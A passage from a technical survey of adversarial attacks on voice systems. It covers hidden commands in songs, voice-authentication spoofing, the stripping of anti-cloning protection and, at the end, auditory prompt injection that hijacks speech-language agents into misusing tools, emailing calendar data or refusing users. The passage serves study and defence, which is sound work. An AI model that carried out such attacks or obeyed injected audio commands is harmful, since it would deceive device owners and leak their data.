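where σ is the size of each trial change. Suppose L(p) = p², whose true gradient at p = 3 is 6. With σ = 0.1 and the directions 1 and −1, the two trials give losses of 9.61 and 8.41, and the formula gives (9.61 − 8.41) / 0.2 = 6. With thousands of numbers to adjust, the estimate is much rougher, and each step takes many trials.

An early query-based attack on DeepSpeech took about 300,000 queries and succeeded less than 40% of the time, according to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021). It also needed the model's prediction scores. Commercial services often charge per query, so such an attack would be expensive.

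### Why altered audio rarely transfers

Transfer requires no queries, but two models have to make the same mistake. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues tested how often this happens. They trained several copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to hide 11 phrases, such as "open the door", in 98 recordings. They then ran the 17,243 resulting samples through one copy with the same random seed and eight that differed only in their seed. The seed determines a model's starting weights.

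None of the first 17,243 samples transferred, and the target phrase did not appear even among the ten most likely transcripts. All 239,968 samples from a second attack method also failed. If the samples in the first set had been independent, the true transfer rate would almost certainly be below 1 in 5,700, but they were not, because many came from the same recording. Abdullah and colleagues attribute the failures to small, unpredictable differences in how graphics processors calculate, which cause even identically configured training runs to produce different models.

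They also tried much easier targets. For each recording, they chose the model's second most likely transcript, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". Quiet perturbations transferred 6.5% of the time and louder ones 40%. For the third most likely transcript, the rates were 3% and 31%.

Abdullah and colleagues concluded that existing white-box attacks posed little threat to products such as Alexa. The only exception they described among optimised attacks was Yuan and colleagues' songs, which transferred from Kaldi to the Chinese company iFlytek's recogniser. They suspected that iFlytek used a version of Kaldi. But in their table of attacks, they also marked *Devil's Whisper*, published the same year, as transferable.

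### Training a substitute

In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) also found that simple transfer rarely worked. When they optimised songs on Kaldi, Google's transcription service recognised at most fragments such as "Hey Google". They also trained a substitute model on Google's answers to about 5,100 queries, but only 25% of the attacks made with the substitute alone worked on Google's voice-command service.

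They succeeded by combining the two models. To train the substitute, they generated spoken commands with synthetic voices, changed their speed or added noise, and submitted them to the target service. They kept the versions that the service transcribed correctly and with high confidence, because these showed which distortions it tolerated. This took about 1,500 queries, far fewer than a direct search would need, because the substitute had to imitate the service on only about ten commands.

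The program then altered a song on Kaldi, continued on the substitute, and switched back if necessary. It checked its progress with the real service more often as the transcript improved. For example, if the normal interval was 30 steps and two words of the command were correct, it checked again after 10 steps. In an attack on Amazon's service with the command "clear notification", the transcript changed from "I don't" to "notification" and then to the full command.

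The researchers played the altered songs to Google Assistant, Google Home, Amazon Echo and Microsoft's Cortana. The commands included "turn off the light", "call my wife" and "navigate to my home", each with the device's wake word. For 98% of the commands, at least one song worked, meaning that the device carried out its command twice in up to 30 plays. A song that works only one time in ten has about an 82% chance of passing this test, so the 98% does not mean that a single play would almost always succeed. In a later comparison, Fang, Zhang and colleagues put the over-the-air success rate at about 50% (*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, 2024).

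Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker's loudspeaker would be 5 centimetres to 2 metres from the device. They also assumed that each company used similar recognisers in its devices and its public transcription service, although Amazon seemed to be an exception. Some songs also worked on Siri, for which Apple offered no such service. No participants in a listening study identified a command after hearing a song once.

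### Searching with only a transcript

Occam, the 2021 attack presented in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, needs only the service's final transcript, whereas *Devil's Whisper* needed its confidence scores. The transcript alone gives a search little guidance at first, because almost every change to an ordinary recording still produces the wrong transcript. Occam therefore starts with audio that the service already transcribes as the target command and changes it to make the command harder to notice. It divides the audio into smaller parts and optimises them together.

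Occam's attacks with audio files succeeded every time on services from companies including Google, Microsoft and Alibaba. The perturbations were on average about 14 decibels weaker than the original audio, or roughly 19% of its amplitude. Fang and colleagues put the number of queries at about 10,000, but a 2022 comparison lists 30,000.

That comparison comes from *When Evil Calls*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues, which describes an attack called TAINT. The attacker joins a video call and plays a sound that another participant's loudspeaker reproduces near a voice assistant. Calling software compresses audio, suppresses noise and loses data on poor connections, all of which can destroy a perturbation. When the researchers sent samples from eight earlier attacks through Zoom, six failed in all ten attempts and one worked once. Occam worked all ten times, but its perturbations had to be almost twice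 as strong as without Zoom.

TAINT mixes a synthetic spoken command into a sound that might occur during a meeting, such as a siren or a passing aircraft. It chooses a sound and a moment that mask the command well, and refines the mixture by estimating gradients from transcripts. The researchers sent each trial through the calling software so that the optimisation accounted for the software's effects. With at most 1,500 queries per sample, all ten commands worked on the transcription services of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM through each of Zoom, Teams, Skype, Webex and Google Meet.

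The attacks worked less consistently on actual devices. The researchers tested Google Assistant on an iPhone 12 Pro Max, Cortana on a laptop and a third-generation Echo, with the loudspeaker at most half a metre away. Depending on the device and the calling program, 4 to 10 of the 10 samples worked on the first play, and 5 to 10 worked within three plays. Google Assistant was hardest to attack through Teams. With the loudspeaker 1.5 metres away, 3 to 6 of 10 samples sent over Zoom worked on Google Assistant on the first play.

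The attack was much harder when someone else was speaking on the call. Only 1 of 10 samples worked on the first play, or 3 of 10 if the researchers had included the expected speech in the optimisation. All ten worked within ten plays, and Zoom did not highlight the attacker as the active speaker. But these perturbations had almost half the amplitude of the surrounding sound, and ten repetitions of a siren or a crying baby might well attract attention. The attack also fails if the victim wears headphones.

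### Changing how a sentence sounds

*SMACK*, published by Yu, Chang and colleagues in 2023, uses a speech generator to change a sentence's prosody (features such as intonation, rhythm and loudness) instead of adding noise. The generator keeps the words and the speaker's voice. People still understand the original sentence, but the recogniser transcribes a different one.

The search combines gradient estimation with an evolutionary stage that can lengthen or shorten the list of prosody settings. The program has access only to the transcript, so it measures how closely the transcript resembles the target in spelling and pronunciation. For example, "book" is two letter changes away from both "back" and "ok", but "back" is an easier target because it sounds more like "book".

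The table gives the results for audio files, with 2,500 combinations of a recording and a target phrase.

| Recogniser | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| CMU Sphinx | 79.7% | 1,386 |
| DeepSpeech 2 | 88.3% | 1,275 |
| Google | 81.8% | 1,149 |
| iFlytek | 90.6% | 908 |
| Microsoft Azure | 84.2% | 1,067 |

The mean success rate of 84.9% includes many targets that kept some of the original sentence's words. Yu and colleagues found that success was generally higher when the target and original were similar. In a separate test with malicious commands, "open the door" always worked, while "transfer evil a thousand dollars" worked 73.3% of the time.

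The 99.2% success rate on speaker recognition comes from two open-source systems with five enrolled speakers each, not from commercial products. The attack also needed the systems' confidence scores.

Over the air, success fell to 56.8% at half a metre and 30.4% at 2 metres. The researchers recorded the sound on four phones but did not test the phones' assistants. The main advantage of changing prosody is natural-sounding speech. Listeners rated its quality at 3.58 out of 5, compared with 3.77 for the originals and 1.89 for samples made with Carlini and Wagner's method.

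The altered speech also evaded a temporal-consistency check. When comparing an attack with a genuine recording, the check rated the attack as more suspicious 92% of the time for conventional perturbations but only 53% of the time for altered prosody, little better than guessing.

### Attacks without any queries

Occam also has a version that needs no queries and worked on commercial devices about half the time. KENKU, a 2023 attack, likewise needs no scores or transcripts to guide its optimisation. Fang and colleagues give its success rates as about 70% for audio files and 80% over the air, although they list its query count as more than zero.

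Their own attack, from 2024, uses four open models with different designs. The program adds a quiet synthetic recording of the command to a song. If x is the song, c the command and μ its volume, the starting point is

x′ = x + μ · c

The program searches for the moment in the song where the smallest μ is enough for all four models to transcribe the command. It then adjusts the added sound on one model at a time, in random order, taking into account the versions it has just produced for the others so that improving the result on one model is less likely to spoil it on another. It allows larger changes where the song is louder and keeps only samples that fool all four models.

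Fang and colleagues report 100% success with audio files submitted to services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI. The average perturbation was about 22 decibels weaker than the song, or 8% of its amplitude. They also report 100% success over the air against Siri on an iPhone 13 and Alexa on a second-generation Echo Dot. In these tests the perturbation was about 16% of the song's amplitude. The loudspeaker stood about 10 centimetres from the device in a quiet office, so the result is little evidence that the attack would work from across a room.

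OpenAI's service used Whisper large-v2, which anyone can download, so an attacker could have calculated the model's gradients directly. The same is possible for commercial voice agents built on open models.

### Do the later successes contradict the 2020 result?

The table compares the attacks by what they need from the target and how well they worked on devices.

| Attack | Information used | Queries | Device results |
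|---|---|---|---|
| *Devil's Whisper* | Transcripts, confidence scores | About 1,500 to train the substitute | 98% of commands, by a lenient test |
| Occam | Transcripts | 10,000–30,000 | Files only |
| TAINT | Transcripts | Up to 1,500 per sample | 4–10 of 10 on first play, within 0.5 m |
| KENKU | None | More than zero | About 80% |
| *SMACK* | Transcripts | 1,157 on average | Recorded on phones, assistants not tested |
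| Zero-query attack | None | 0 | 100% at about 10 cm |

Most of these results do not conflict with Abdullah and colleagues' experiment. Occam, TAINT and *SMACK* search for audio that works on the target service itself, and *Devil's Whisper* trains a substitute to imitate the target. TAINT and *Devil's Whisper* rely on transfer mainly to move from a company's transcription service to its assistant, whose recognisers may be closely related.

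The tests of the zero-query attack included transfer between unrelated models. Ten of the 16 open models tested were larger versions of the four used to create the samples, but the other six, including four versions of Whisper, had different designs. The reported 100% success rate contradicts any general claim that optimised audio cannot transfer.

However, the zero-query attack starts with a spoken command, which every recogniser is designed to transcribe. The samples in the 2020 experiment started with a recording of something else and had to exploit peculiarities of one model. The zero-query attack may therefore succeed partly because the target service can recognise the quiet command under the music. Testing the mix of song and command before optimisation would show how much of the success comes from the command alone. Using several models and stronger perturbations probably helps too,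 since louder samples transferred better in Abdullah and colleagues' easier tests.

Their finding still holds for the kind of attack they tested, which used one model and an arbitrary target phrase. Their conclusion about commercial assistants was too optimistic, because attackers have other ways to reach those assistants.

### What else protects an assistant

An attacker can activate an assistant by including the wake word in the audio, as in the *Devil's Whisper* and TAINT attacks. The ten phrases in Fang and colleagues' tests contain no wake word, so a complete attack on an idle device would also need one. Including it makes the hidden phrase longer and adds another part that can fail.

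Voice matching protects better if the assistant checks the whole command, because a song with a hidden command does not normally contain the owner's voice. The phones and tablets in the 2020 laser tests checked only the wake-up phrase. Attackers can also target the voice check itself, in some cases without any queries.

A spoken confirmation helps if the owner is listening, but an attacker can add a well-timed "yes" to the recording. A PIN is harder to bypass if the device limits guesses. A phone can also require the owner to unlock it before it sends money or opens a website. The attack may then produce the right transcript without causing the intended harm. Tests on transcription services cannot measure this protection, and a test that only switches off a light may not trigger it.

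An assistant could also reject commands that come from a loudspeaker. Abdullah and colleagues considered one such detector promising because it worked from 5 metres away, even against an attacker who knew how it operated. Another worked only within 6 centimetres. A reliable detector would block all the over-the-air attacks in the table, including those that sound natural, but it would not protect a service that accepts audio files.

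Companies can make attacks harder by limiting queries and hiding confidence scores, but neither measure stops an attack that needs no queries. Updates to the recogniser may break existing attack samples, and Fang and colleagues warn that older attacks may perform differently because manufacturers change their systems. However, an attacker can create new samples for the updated system, so an update not designed as a defence may protect it only temporarily.

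### Newer assistants and real crimes

The device results in the table do not show how well these attacks would work on assistants from 2025 and 2026. The newest phone in Fang and colleagues' tests dates from 2021, and Microsoft has since retired the Cortana app and Skype. Ning and colleagues' 2025 ultrasound tests included newer devices, but ultrasound delivers an ordinary command, so those results do not show that a newer recogniser would misinterpret an altered song.

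These studies also do not confirm any malicious use outside research. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker opening a garage door through a video call, but only as a possible scenario. Burger King's 2017 commercial did activate assistants in people's homes, but it used plain speech to advertise a product. A hidden command could be difficult to identify afterwards, because the assistant's history might show only the words it recognised, as it would for a genuine request. Investigators would probably need the original audio to tell the two apart.

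## Attacks on speaker recognition and speech synthesis

An attacker can get past a voice check by playing a recording of the owner's voice, imitating it, or altering another person's speech so that the software identifies it as the owner's.

### Scores and thresholds

A speaker recogniser compares the embedding of each new recording, v, with a reference embedding, e, from the user's enrolment. A common measure is cosine similarity:

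score = (e · v) / (‖e‖ · ‖v‖)

The score depends on the angle between the two vectors, not on their lengths. If e = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the score is (12 + 12) / (5 · 5) = 0.96. If v = (4, −3), the score is 0. Real embeddings contain many more numbers, but the calculation is the same.

A verification system accepts the speaker if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose ten attempts by the real user and ten by strangers produce these invented scores:

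- User: 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74, 0.79, 0.83, 0.88
- Strangers: 0.05, 0.11, 0.16, 0.20, 0.24, 0.29, 0.33, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52

| Threshold | Strangers accepted | User rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.46 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The first kind of error is a false acceptance and the second is a false rejection. At a threshold of 0.46, both rates are 10%, which is this system's equal error rate. A bank might prefer a threshold of 0.60 and ask some customers to repeat themselves, while a smart speaker that only picks a playlist could use 0.30.

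These rates apply to strangers who do not try to pass as the user. An attacker who scores 0.24 must gain 0.22 to reach a threshold of 0.46, or 0.36 to reach 0.60. A stricter threshold makes the attack harder, but a low false acceptance rate is not evidence that a system can resist someone who deliberately raises their score.

In speaker identification, an open-set system picks the enrolled speaker with the highest score and then applies a threshold, so it can reject an outsider. A closed-set system has no threshold and always names one of the enrolled speakers.

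### Four ways to pass as someone else

The main attacks differ in what the attacker needs and in whose voice people hear.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Whose voice people hear |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | A recording of the victim | The victim's |
| Human imitation | Skill at mimicry | An approximation of the victim's |
| Cloning | Samples of the victim and a synthesis system | The victim's, if the clone is good |
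| Adversarial perturbation | Another person's speech, and access to the recogniser or a substitute | The other person's |

A replayed recording usually fails if the system requires a particular phrase, because it contains only what the victim happened to say, whereas a voice clone can say any phrase. A human imitator can also respond to an unexpected question. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) mentions human impersonation only briefly, as one of several spoofing attacks that earlier surveys covered.

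In *Attacking Speaker Recognition with Deep Generative Models*, Cai, Doshi and Valle (2018) tested samples from WaveNet and SampleRNN, two early neural speech generators, on a small recogniser. The recogniser attributed none of them to the intended speaker, even though the WaveNet samples sounded very similar to that person. The researchers had more success with a generator trained to separate the target's speech from other people's, and 88% of its outputs passed as the target. But these outputs were spectrograms fed directly into the recogniser, so the test involved no sound.

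By 2021 an attacker could clone a voice with public tools and less than five minutes of the victim's speech, according to *Hello, It's Me* (2021). Newer "zero-shot" cloning systems need only a few seconds of speech and no training on the victim's voice. Kamel and colleagues conclude that cloned voices now routinely fool both people and machines. As evidence that voice authentication is vulnerable, they cite several large frauds, including the theft of $25 million from the engineering company Arup in 2024. But in the cases they describe, the fake voices deceived employees, not speaker recognisers.

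### Finding a secret threshold

An adversarial perturbation has to raise the score above a threshold that the attacker usually doesn't know. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) solved this problem in *Who is Real Bob?* with FAKEBOB, which they present as the first targeted black-box attack on speaker recognition. The only other black-box attack they knew of was untargeted and was developed at about the same time, so untargeted attacks did not clearly come before targeted ones in this area.

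FAKEBOB needs the system's scores and decisions. For verification, it adjusts a recording x to minimise

max(θ − S(x), −κ)

where S(x) is the score, θ the threshold and κ a safety margin. With κ = 0, the search stops as soon as the system accepts the recording. A larger margin makes the recording more likely to work on other systems but requires a stronger perturbation.

To estimate the threshold θ, the program starts with a rejected recording and raises its score in stages. Suppose θ is 1.45 and the recording scores 1.00. The program sets a goal of 1.10, 10% higher, and alters the recording until it reaches that score. If the system still rejects it, the next goal is 1.20, and so on. The system first accepts the recording at a score between 1.40 and 1.50, and the program uses that score as its estimate. In a test with a real threshold of 1.45, the program produced an estimate of 1.47 in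 about ten minutes.

The program estimates the gradient by random trials, as some attacks on speech recognition do. It uses 50 slightly altered versions of the recording at each step.

When Chen and colleagues submitted the altered speech as files, 99% passed as the target on two open-source identification systems. The attacks took an average of about 4,300 queries on one system and 1,900 on the other. The paper reports the perturbation as about 0.07% of the speech, which is a ratio of power; by amplitude it was about 2.7%. Both systems were lenient, accepting 8% and 11% of ordinary strangers without an attack. All the attacks on the Chinese company TalentedSoft's system also succeeded, with an average of about 2,500 queries. This is stronger evidence because that system accepted only 0.15% of strangers.

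Microsoft's Azure service did not reveal scores, so the researchers tried samples made for an open-source system. Azure's identification service accepted 26% of them as the target. Its verification service returned an error message about noise for 190 of 200 samples and accepted one of the other ten. The paper reports this as a 10% success rate, but the rate across all 200 samples was 0.5%.

The researchers also played samples in a room and submitted the recordings. Against an open-source identification system, all the attacks worked at up to 1 metre, 70% at 2 metres, 40% at 4 metres and 10% at 8 metres. Against Azure, the paper reports 70% success at 1 metre. The Azure test included only samples that had already worked as files, so about 18% of the original samples would have passed both tests.

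The attack needed far more noise to survive playback over the air. In the tests at different distances, the perturbation's amplitude was roughly 40% of the speech's. In a listening study, people heard noise in 85% of the samples that worked over the air, compared with 11% of ordinary recordings. They still judged the speaker's identity about as well as they did for unaltered speech.

### One sound for many speakers

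FAKEBOB needs a new search for each recording. In *Real-Time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020), Xie, Shi and colleagues instead created universal perturbations, each of which makes a recogniser misidentify many people as one chosen speaker. They optimised one second of noise over a large set of recordings and repeated it to cover speech of any length.

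This was a white-box attack on a closed-set system with 109 enrolled speakers. The researchers made a separate perturbation to target each speaker and added it to other speakers' recordings. The table shows how often these digital attacks made the system identify the target speaker.

| Noise level | Amplitude relative to speech | Average success | Success for the hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
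| −18.84 dB | 11.4% | 99.95% | 98.47% |
| −23.27 dB | 6.9% | 98.40% | 95.31% |
| −33.96 dB | 2.0% | 83.82% | 53.32% |

The quietest version of the attack failed about one time in six, and almost half the time for the hardest target. Attacking a closed-set system is also easier than attacking a verification system, because a closed-set system cannot reject a recording that matches none of its enrolled speakers well.

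Xie and colleagues simulated playback in one room, using different positions for optimisation and testing. At −18.84 dB, average success was 90.19% when the optimisation included echoes and 1.33% when it didn't. They did not test the attack in a real room. Their simulation also applied the same echoes to the speech and the perturbation, as if both came from one loudspeaker. In their proposed attack, a hidden loudspeaker plays the perturbation while the victim speaks from somewhere else, so the echoes would differ.

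Preparing the noise in advance makes the attack fast. Launching it took 0.015 seconds, compared with at least 15 seconds for noise made for one recording. This is at least a 1,000-fold improvement, although the paper reports it as 100-fold.

### Commercial systems without queries

*QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) removes the need to query the target system while preparing the attack. The attacker enrols the victim in several open-source recognisers, using recordings from sources such as social media. A program then searches for a perturbation that all of them accept. During the search, it adds echoes and noise, changes the speed, and deletes short stretches of sound or individual frequencies. A perturbation that still works after these changes is less likely to depend on quirks of one model.

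The researchers first submitted the altered recordings as files to commercial identification services. The two columns separate cases where the attacker had the recordings of the victim that the service had used for enrolment from cases where the attacker did not.

| Service | Same recordings | Different recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 82.8% |
| iFlytek | 46.1% | 39.5% |
| TalentedSoft | 40.1% | 27.4% |

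The last column is more realistic, since an attacker would rarely have the enrolment recordings. In the same test, samples made with FAKEBOB worked on Azure at most 4.2% of the time. FAKEBOB's earlier rate of 26% came from a test with much stronger perturbations and fewer enrolled speakers.

When the researchers played the altered recordings to commercial voice assistants, Google Assistant accepted 60% as the target speaker, Siri 46% and Alibaba's TMall Genie 70%.

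In the file tests, the perturbation had about 29% of the speech's amplitude, although Chen and colleagues call the attack imperceptible. The altered speech scored 1.18 on a standard measure of speech quality that runs from about 1 (bad) to 4.5 (excellent). Their listening study tested whether people thought the altered voice and the target's voice belonged to the same person, not whether they noticed the noise. Listeners answered yes 20% of the time, compared with 39.3% for cloned voices. A listener would therefore probably notice the noise but not mistake the speaker for the target.

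In text-dependent verification, QFA2SR's success rates were 26 to 52 percentage points higher than those of an open-source cloning tool. The researchers say this is because the clones lost much of the victim's prosody. Cloning has improved since, so this ranking may no longer hold. An attacker with recordings of the victim can now use either method, but cloning requires no knowledge of speaker recognition.

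### What playback costs the attacker

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of playback on a larger scale in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*. Their dataset, AdvSV 2.0, contains about 630,000 altered recordings from attacks on four open-source recognisers. They played the samples through three loudspeakers and recorded them on three phones in a soundproof studio, with the loudspeaker 30 centimetres from the phone.

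The table gives results for RawNet, which learns its own features from the waveform, and ECAPA, which uses mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. The last column gives results for attacks whose optimisation included a neural network that simulates playback.

| Recogniser attacked | Models the attacker used | As files | Played aloud | Played aloud, with simulated playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet | RawNet | 100% | 33.5% | 66.9% |
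| RawNet | The three others | 88.9% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| ECAPA | ECAPA | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ECAPA | The three others | 70.3% | 57.8% | 75.8% |

When the audio was supplied as files, the attack that used RawNet's weights worked better, but after playback the attack made without them worked more than twice as often. The attack that used the weights probably exploited details that a loudspeaker does not reproduce, whereas one that has to fool three other models relies on more robust features. Wang and colleagues attribute RawNet's results to its learned features, which playback disturbs more than it disturbs cepstral coefficients.

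The short distance and the quiet studio favoured these attacks. FAKEBOB's success rate had already fallen to 40% at 4 metres.

### Speech synthesis as a target

The cloning attacks above all use speech synthesis as a tool. An attacker can also target the synthesis system itself, for example to make it produce poor-quality speech or use the wrong voice.

An attacker could corrupt a speech synthesiser's training data to insert a backdoor. The model would behave normally until it received a trigger, such as an unusual word in the text, and would then produce speech of the attacker's choosing. There is little evidence for this threat. Kamel and colleagues describe data poisoning in audio as underexplored, without standard benchmarks or definitions of what the attacker can do. Their survey concerns attacks on voice authentication, and findings about poisoned speaker recognisers do not show how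 easily someone could insert a backdoor into a synthesiser.

Better evidence exists for attacks that alter the recordings a system copies. In zero-shot cloning, a perturbation in the reference recording can change what the speaker encoder extracts, so the system produces clear speech in a different voice. If someone instead fine-tunes a model on recordings of the victim, altered recordings can disrupt training and make the resulting speech unclear.

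Researchers developed most of these methods to protect people from voice cloning, but nothing in the mathematics restricts them to that purpose. An attacker could alter the recordings a patient made for an assistive speech device and spoil the synthetic voice. The studies of protective perturbations do not test this possibility.

### Recordings that resist cloning

AntiFake, a 2023 method by Yu, Zhai and Zhang, alters a recording so that the speaker encoder computes the wrong embedding. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) explains that AntiFake optimises the perturbation on several models so that it also works on others. The owner publishes only the altered recording. It should still sound like them, but any clone made from it should not.

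Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSpeech*, argue that methods like AntiFake are not enough because they protect against zero-shot cloning but not against fine-tuning. A clone that doesn't resemble the victim may also be good enough for a criminal to hide their own voice. SafeSpeech therefore tries to make the synthetic speech both unlike the victim's voice and poor in quality.

It does this by making the recording seem easy to learn. In simplified notation, it looks for a perturbation that will

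minimise over δ: L(G(x + δ), x) + α · P(x + δ)

where G is a speech synthesiser, L its error in reproducing the recording x, and P a penalty for audible changes. A model learns by correcting its errors. If the perturbation makes those errors small from the start, training changes little and the model learns little about the voice. *Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice Protection* (2024) had already proposed such "unlearnable audio".

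The owner doesn't know which synthesiser a criminal will use, and different models are trained to reduce different errors. One model has eight error measures and another has five. Some measures, such as the error in predicting how long each sound lasts, depend only on the text, so changing the audio cannot affect them. Zhang and colleagues therefore concentrate on errors in the mel spectrogram, which are relevant to more models, and add a second objective that makes the synthetic speech resemble noise.

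SafeSpeech's developers tested it on ten synthesis models and report that it worked better than AntiFake and two other methods. Most participants in their listening study thought speech cloned from protected recordings would not deceive them. Creating a perturbation for one speaker took 10.6 seconds, after which the system could protect continuous speech. The developers also report that the protection survived attempts to remove it.

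In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic about protection against zero-shot cloning. They tested three protective methods with six cloning systems and found that existing audio-cleaning techniques removed a considerable part of the protection. Their own cleaning technique restored the voice more accurately.

To remove a perturbation that protects a recording from voice cloning, the attack first uses a diffusion model, which adds random noise to the recording in small steps and then removes it. Each noising step multiplies the signal by √(1 − β) and adds noise with variance β. Suppose the speech has a strength of 1, the perturbation a strength of 0.03, and β is 0.001. After ten steps, 99.5% of the speech's amplitude remains and the added noise has a strength of about 0.1, enough to cover the perturbation but not the speech. After 1,000 steps, only 61% remains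 and the noise is stronger than the speech. The attack therefore needs enough steps to cover the perturbation, but not so many that they erase details of the voice that the cloning system needs.

A second model restores those details. It uses a transcript of the recording and the average spectrum of each phoneme as a guide, because protective perturbations mainly change the speaker's characteristics and leave the words intact. The researchers trained this model on pairs of clean recordings and their purified versions, so the attacker needs no examples of the protection. Fan and colleagues found it difficult to create a perturbation that survived purification, even when the protector knew the complete purification model.

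These findings do not directly refute SafeSpeech, since Fan and colleagues studied zero-shot cloning and SafeSpeech also covers fine-tuning. But an attacker, like an eavesdropper, can keep a recording until better software appears. Both papers also assume that the attacker cannot obtain an unprotected recording. For anyone whose voice is already online, a few seconds of older audio may make the protection irrelevant.

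### Detecting altered and synthetic voices

Because protection can fail, systems also need to detect fake or altered speech. One method purifies the incoming audio and compares the speaker recogniser's scores before and after. A large change suggests a perturbation. Another method, one-class classification, trains a model only on genuine speech and flags anything too different. It needs no examples of attacks, so in principle it can detect new ones.

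Wang and colleagues tested both methods on AdvSV 2.0. They measured false alarms separately for genuine speech from audiobooks and from YouTube.

| Detector | Equal error rate | False alarms, audiobooks | False alarms, YouTube | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purify and compare | 19.8% | 5.2% | 17.3% | 30.0% |
| One-class, basic | 37.4% | 8.0% | 65.7% | 38.1% |
| One-class, improved | 11.2% | 2.6% | 19.9% | 11.2% |

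The basic one-class detector was trained only on audiobooks and misclassified most of the YouTube speech as attacks. The improved version was also trained on YouTube recordings but still flagged one in five genuine YouTube clips. Speech from a source not included in training might cause more false alarms.

Even the best detector would be hard to use alone. Suppose 10 of 10,000 login attempts are attacks. With a miss rate of 11.2% and an overall false alarm rate of 11.3%, the detector would catch about nine attacks and wrongly flag about 1,130 genuine users.

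The test may also make detection after playback look easier than it is. About 93% of the altered recordings had gone through a loudspeaker, while the genuine ones came directly from existing collections. The detector may therefore have recognised traces of playback instead of the perturbation. Recognising playback would still be useful for a phone that expects live speech, but less so for a service that receives genuine recordings of varying quality.

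The 11.2% error rate applies to perturbed speech and should not be used as an estimate for cloned voices, especially those from generators new to the detector. Kamel and colleagues judge existing defences against spoofing to be largely reactive and open to attacks that adapt to them. *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) presents one such attack, which trains the vocoder itself to evade a detector. Earlier attacks added noise to the speech after generating it, but this method needs no further processing and takes no longer to generate speech. A detector's error rate on ordinary synthetic speech may therefore greatly understate how often it would miss speech from a generator trained to evade it.

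## Attacks on speech-language models and voice agents, from 2024

Whisper can transcribe speech or translate it into English, and a prompt token selects the task. In 2024 Vyas Raina and Mark Gales, who also worked on *Muting Whisper*, showed in *Controlling Whisper* that a short optimised sound placed in front of a recording could override this setting. The model then translated the speech even though the software had set it to transcribe. Like the sound that silences Whisper, this one worked on recordings that the researchers had not used in the optimisation.

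The attacker changed only the audio, but the model behaved as if the prompt had changed. Whisper has few tasks to switch between, so the worst result is text in the wrong language. A speech-language model can attempt almost any task described to it. A voice agent connects such a model to tools, so it can also send emails or download files.

### How audio enters a language model

Many voice assistants still transcribe speech and pass the text to a language model. This adds delay and discards everything about the sound except the words. Newer systems feed the audio directly into the language model. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of doing this.

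Some models convert sound into discrete tokens. An encoder describes each short stretch of audio with a list of numbers, and the software replaces that list with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. Suppose the codebook has two entries, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the encoder produces (0.9, 0.2). The first entry is about 0.22 away and the second about 1.20, so the software picks the first. The language model then treats that entry's index much like a word in its vocabulary.

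Other models use continuous features. A small network called an adapter converts the encoder's output into vectors like those the language model uses to represent words. These vectors are not rounded to entries in a codebook, so they preserve more detail about the sound. Hybrid models combine both kinds of input.

In all three designs, the language model receives a single sequence that contains the developer's instructions s, the user's request q and the audio a. It chooses each token of its answer according to

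P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, s, q, a)

Nothing in this formula marks q as an instruction and a as material to analyse. The model has to learn the difference in training, and voice chat makes this harder because the user's instruction is often audio too. If someone asks aloud for a summary of a recorded meeting, the request and the recording both arrive as sound.

Auditory prompt injection exploits this confusion. The attacker is a third party who controls the recording but cannot see or change the user's request. In an audio jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is the user, who tries to make the model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse.

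### From a chosen transcript to a chosen action

The simplest injection is a recording of someone speaking the attacker's command. The user can hear it, and it works only on models that follow spoken instructions. Chen and colleagues credit a 2023 study by Bagdasaryan and others with the first attempt to hide the instruction. However, that study covered only a few cases on two models, and the added noise was audible.

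Chen and colleagues' attack, AudioHijack, alters a recording so that the model writes the attacker's text in its answer. The optimisation resembles that of Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack, which also made a model output chosen text. But a transcription service displays the text, while the software around an agent may recognise it as a request to use a tool and carry it out.

Producing the text is therefore only part of the attack. In one test, Voxtral-Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral AI, had to look up the user's calendar and then email the entries to someone. The researchers multiplied the share of attempts that led to tool calls, the share of those calls with correct syntax, and the share of the remaining calls that ran as intended:

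0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.59

The attacker's text appeared in 89% of the answers, but the attack achieved its goal in only 59%. The model often prompted the user to confirm before sending the email.

The researchers tried to make the model do six things: misuse tools, spread false information, deliver a malicious link, adopt a different persona, refuse requests, and claim that it could not hear the audio. All six attacks are targeted, but the last two also deny service to the user.

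### Preparing for requests the attacker cannot see

A perturbation optimised for "summarise this meeting" may fail when the user asks who spoke first. AudioHijack therefore optimises one recording over a collection of possible requests. If x′ is the altered recording, M the model and t the attacker's text, the program will, in simplified notation,

minimise over x′: average over q of L(M(x′, q), t) + α · D(x′) + β · A(x′)

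Here D measures how far the alteration departs from ordinary reverberation, and A is a penalty applied when the model's attention to the recording is too low.

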